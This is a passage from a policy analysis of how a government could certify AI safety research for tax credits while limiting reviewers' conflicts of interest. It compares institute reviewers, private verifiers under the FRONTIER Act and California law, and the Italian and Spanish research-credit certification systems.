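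Wrongly certifying research for a tax credit wastes money but does not endanger lives, so a government could accept more risk than it would when certifying an aircraft. Even so, an attestation signed by Matrix's safety team would have the same conflict of interest as an approval by a Boeing engineer. An institute short of reviewers should be particularly wary of handing more of the work back to developers.

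### Safeguards and what they cost

| Risk | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal could cost the institute access to models | A separate certifying unit with no role in access negotiations | Reviewers have less contact with the staff who know the developers best |
| Claimants help to fund the institute | Central funding from taxes or a flat levy | The legislature has to provide the money or charge applicants |
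| A company steers its files to a friendly reviewer | Random assignment among qualified reviewers | Some files go to a less suitable specialist |
| A reviewer has shares, grants or joint research with a claimant | Disclosure and recusal, meaning that the reviewer steps aside | Fewer specialists are available |
| A reviewer hopes for a job with a claimant | A cooling-off period before taking one | Recruitment becomes harder |
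| Reviewers are too lenient or too harsh | A second review of a random sample | About $83,000 a year for 100 projects |
| Reviewers prefer certain research methods | Published reasons and an appeal to a new expert | More writing, and disputes over what to keep secret |
| The institute gradually favours some developers | An outside audit of approval rates by claimant | Reliable results take years |

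A separate unit is the most direct answer to the access problem, but it would be too small to cover every branch of AI safety. Under the earlier assumptions, 100 projects would need about five reviewers, who would have to consult outside experts, many with their own ties to developers. The unit would also need its own head and budget, because reviewers are not independent of the testing team if that team's manager decides on their promotions.

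Central funding would be cheap. Reviewing 100 projects would cost about $1.2 million by the earlier estimate, so a levy of $12,000 per project would cover it. Every applicant would pay the same amount whether or not its application succeeded, though the law could exempt small claims.

Recusal is harder, because it removes the people who know the subject. Suppose three of the unit's five reviewers understand interpretability, and each independently has a 30% chance of a disqualifying tie to Matrix. The chance that at least two of them could review Project A is:

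0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

In the other 22% of cases, the unit would have to find an outsider or accept a reviewer with a disclosed tie. It might reasonably accept the tie if it were minor, such as a joint paper from six years ago, and the other reviewer had no ties.

American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests. Ethics rules also generally bar them from cases involving an employer they left within the past year. Neither rule stops a reviewer from approving a company's project and then joining that company. For a year after leaving, senior bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised. An AI certifier could adopt a similar ban, limited to companies whose projects the reviewer had handled. If the certifier paid departing staff during the ban, one person on a $200,000 salary would add about a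 sixth to the cost of reviewing 100 projects.

A second review matters most for catching wrongful approvals, because nobody will appeal if reviewers wrongly approve Project A, whereas Matrix will appeal a wrongful refusal. Having a second reviewer spend three days on each of 20 files, chosen at random from 100, would take 60 days and cost about $83,000. The second reviewer should not know the first decision or, where possible, the company's name, though in such a small field they will sometimes guess the company.

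The institute should use these results to monitor its reviewers. If it also withdrew certificates whenever a second reader disagreed, honest companies could not rely on them.

Publishing the institute's reasons would let outside researchers see how it decided borderline cases, but a developer could hide too much by calling it a trade secret. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, addresses a similar problem in safety reports. It would require developers to describe and justify each redaction, and would let certain officials request a review, with a decision due within 30 days. For tax certificates, the law would also have to allow publication despite tax confidentiality.

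An auditor from outside the institute could compare approval rates by claimant, but chance alone would produce large differences. Suppose five developers each submit 20 projects a year, and every project has a 50% chance of approval. A particular developer has about a 2% chance of winning at least 15 approvals, but there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the five will. The auditor should treat such a result as a reason to read the files. After five years, 60 approvals out of a developer's 100 projects would be nearly as unlikely as 15 out of 20.

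One developer's projects may also be approved more often because its research is better. The auditor could check this by comparing the original reviews with second reviews of the same projects by new reviewers. If the new reviewers approved Matrix's projects much less often than the original reviewers did, and no other developer had such a gap, research quality would not explain the difference.

None of these measures would stop a minister from asking the institute to treat a company leniently because it was considering a new data centre. The law could forbid ministers to intervene in individual claims and require the institute to publish any attempt. Ministers would still control the institute's budget and appoint its head, and they could legitimately change priorities through general rules, as officials did with the policy factors in Section 48C.

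### Private verifiers in American bills and laws

The *FRONTIER Act* would require the largest AI developers to retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private body that would assess how well they managed catastrophic risks and report at least every six months. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

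Cybersecurity Dive reports that an earlier draft would have had CAISI certify these organisations. The later bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in a House committee.

Hadfield, who helped develop the idea, argues that giving CAISI more money would not be enough because adequate tests do not exist yet. She thinks a market for verification would attract the investment and talent needed to invent them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, says that competing verifiers could keep improving their methods, and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed in practice. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes that the bill stays flexible by not fixing detailed technical standards in law.

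The argument for competition is stronger for testing models than for certifying research. Companies could compete to develop better tests for dangerous abilities, but every reviewer for a tax credit needs to apply the same definition. If certifiers competed by interpreting "serves safety" differently, applicants would look for the most generous interpretation.

California has already passed two related laws, one setting up a framework for verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct the audits that the second law covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade group warned that they would add to a patchwork of standards.

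According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* page, the California rules bar auditors from negotiating for or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. Auditors also cannot take on an audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. However, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the *FRONTIER Act* would bar new state obligations on developers for auditing and verifying catastrophic risks.

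Connecticut may produce some evidence on how private verification works. According to Fathom, the state will approve up to five organisations in a multi-year pilot, and a University of Connecticut institute will evaluate it. The evaluators would learn most if independent experts repeated a sample of the verifiers' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

### The objection that clients choose and pay

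The main objection to private verifiers is that the company under review chooses and pays them. If developers avoid strict verifiers, lenient ones will get more work and the others will learn to be lenient too, even if no verifier promises a good report in return for being hired.

The *FRONTIER Act* would have the Under Secretary write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and license a verifier only after finding it independent of the AI industry. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before officials saw the reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verifiers were. The bill would also ban payments that depend on the result of a separate yearly compliance audit.

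But a developer would still select its verifier. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, but the bill does not require random checks. It also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit wilful misconduct, which removes one reason to be careful. Much would therefore depend on the licensing office, and the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists many other duties the office would have, such as handling incident reports and reviewing which developers the law covers.

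Khan says the usual remedies are to rotate auditors and have someone independent select them. Khan also questions the need for private assessors when there are only about five leading developers, because a government team could be quicker to set up and harder to capture. For a tax credit, this reasoning applies to the large claims but not to hundreds of small ones.

### Italy and Spain

Italy already uses private certifiers for research tax credits, under rules set out in the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *Decreto del Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri 15 settembre 2023* (2023). A company picks an individual, consultancy, university or other body from a register kept by the industry ministry. The certifier, or the technical expert who signs for it, needs a relevant degree and experience with at least 15 funded research or innovation projects in the past three years. That experience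 can consist of preparing applications, so some certifiers come from the business of helping companies get funding.

The certifier must declare that it has no conflict of interest, including through a spouse or close relatives, and no financial interest in the company or the certified investment. It then sends its certificate to the ministry, which checks the form and examines the substance of some certificates under a control plan. If the ministry does not ask for documents within 90 days, the certificate becomes binding on the tax authority, but only on whether the work qualifies. The company pays the government a fee of €252, separate from the certifier's own charge.

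Italian certificates give companies strong protection because a tax assessment that contradicts a valid certificate is void, as Paparella (2026) explains in *La certificazione dei crediti d'imposta per attività di ricerca e sviluppo*. Before certification existed, Italian courts disagreed about whether the tax authority had to consult the ministry before rejecting a project on technical grounds. Paparella welcomes the ministry's involvement because it should remove much of that uncertainty.

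The ministry can still annul a certificate after the 90 days if it finds that the work did not qualify, and a court can examine the certificate's reasoning. Paparella notes that the law does not distinguish between credits a company used before the annulment and those it used afterwards. An honest company might have to repay the credit, although Paparella argues that it should not owe penalties or interest.

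The decree does less to prevent bad judgment by certifiers. The ministry can remove them from the register if they no longer meet the requirements or fail to send it documents, but the listed grounds do not include repeatedly approving ineligible projects. A lenient certifier could therefore lose some certificates but stay on the register.

Spain gives the government a larger part in each decision. A company chooses and pays a certification body approved by the national accreditation agency. The body's experts write a technical report, and the science ministry then issues its own report, which binds the tax authority. A lenient certifier could still influence the ministry, but its opinion would not become binding if officials failed to respond.

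| | Gujarat experiment | *FRONTIER Act* | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Researchers, at random | The developer | The company | The company |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer | The company | The company |
| Who checks the work | Independent engineers repeat a random 20% of readings | The Under Secretary can order another assessment | The ministry examines some certificates in substance | The ministry reviews the report before deciding |

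For a safety credit, the government could use private certifiers without letting companies choose them. Matrix would pay the $12,000 levy into a central fund, the tax authority would pick a qualified certifier at random, and a public scientist would repeat a sample of the reviews. This would copy most of the Gujarat reforms, but certifiers would still have some incentive to be lenient. A certifier that hoped to win a large testing contract from Matrix would not want to upset it over a $12,000 certificate. The law would have to bar certifiers from doing other business with claimants, which might leave very few willing to take the work.

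### How independent a certifier could be

In such a small field, it is unrealistic to expect a certifier with no conflicts of interest. France's research ministry has trouble finding independent experts even for ordinary research claims. Scientists employed by a tax authority, as in Canada, would not need access to models, but they might have to consult the same outside experts.

Some conflicts are easy to eliminate. Nobody should review a company's claim if they own its shares, hold a grant from it or are discussing a job with it. A claimant should not choose its reviewer or donate to the certifying unit. These rules would cost little compared with a $1 million credit.

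The institute's need for access to models is harder to deal with, because a separate unit would remove only some of the pressure. A legal right to test models would help far more, although a legislature would probably grant it for reasons unrelated to tax.

Requiring the institute to control conflicts of interest is therefore the better standard, provided that somebody outside it can check whether the controls work. The institute should publish how often reviewers new to a case disagree with its original decision, with separate figures for large developers and other applicants. If its reviewers keep favouring large developers despite the safeguards, the legislature should move the decisions to another body.
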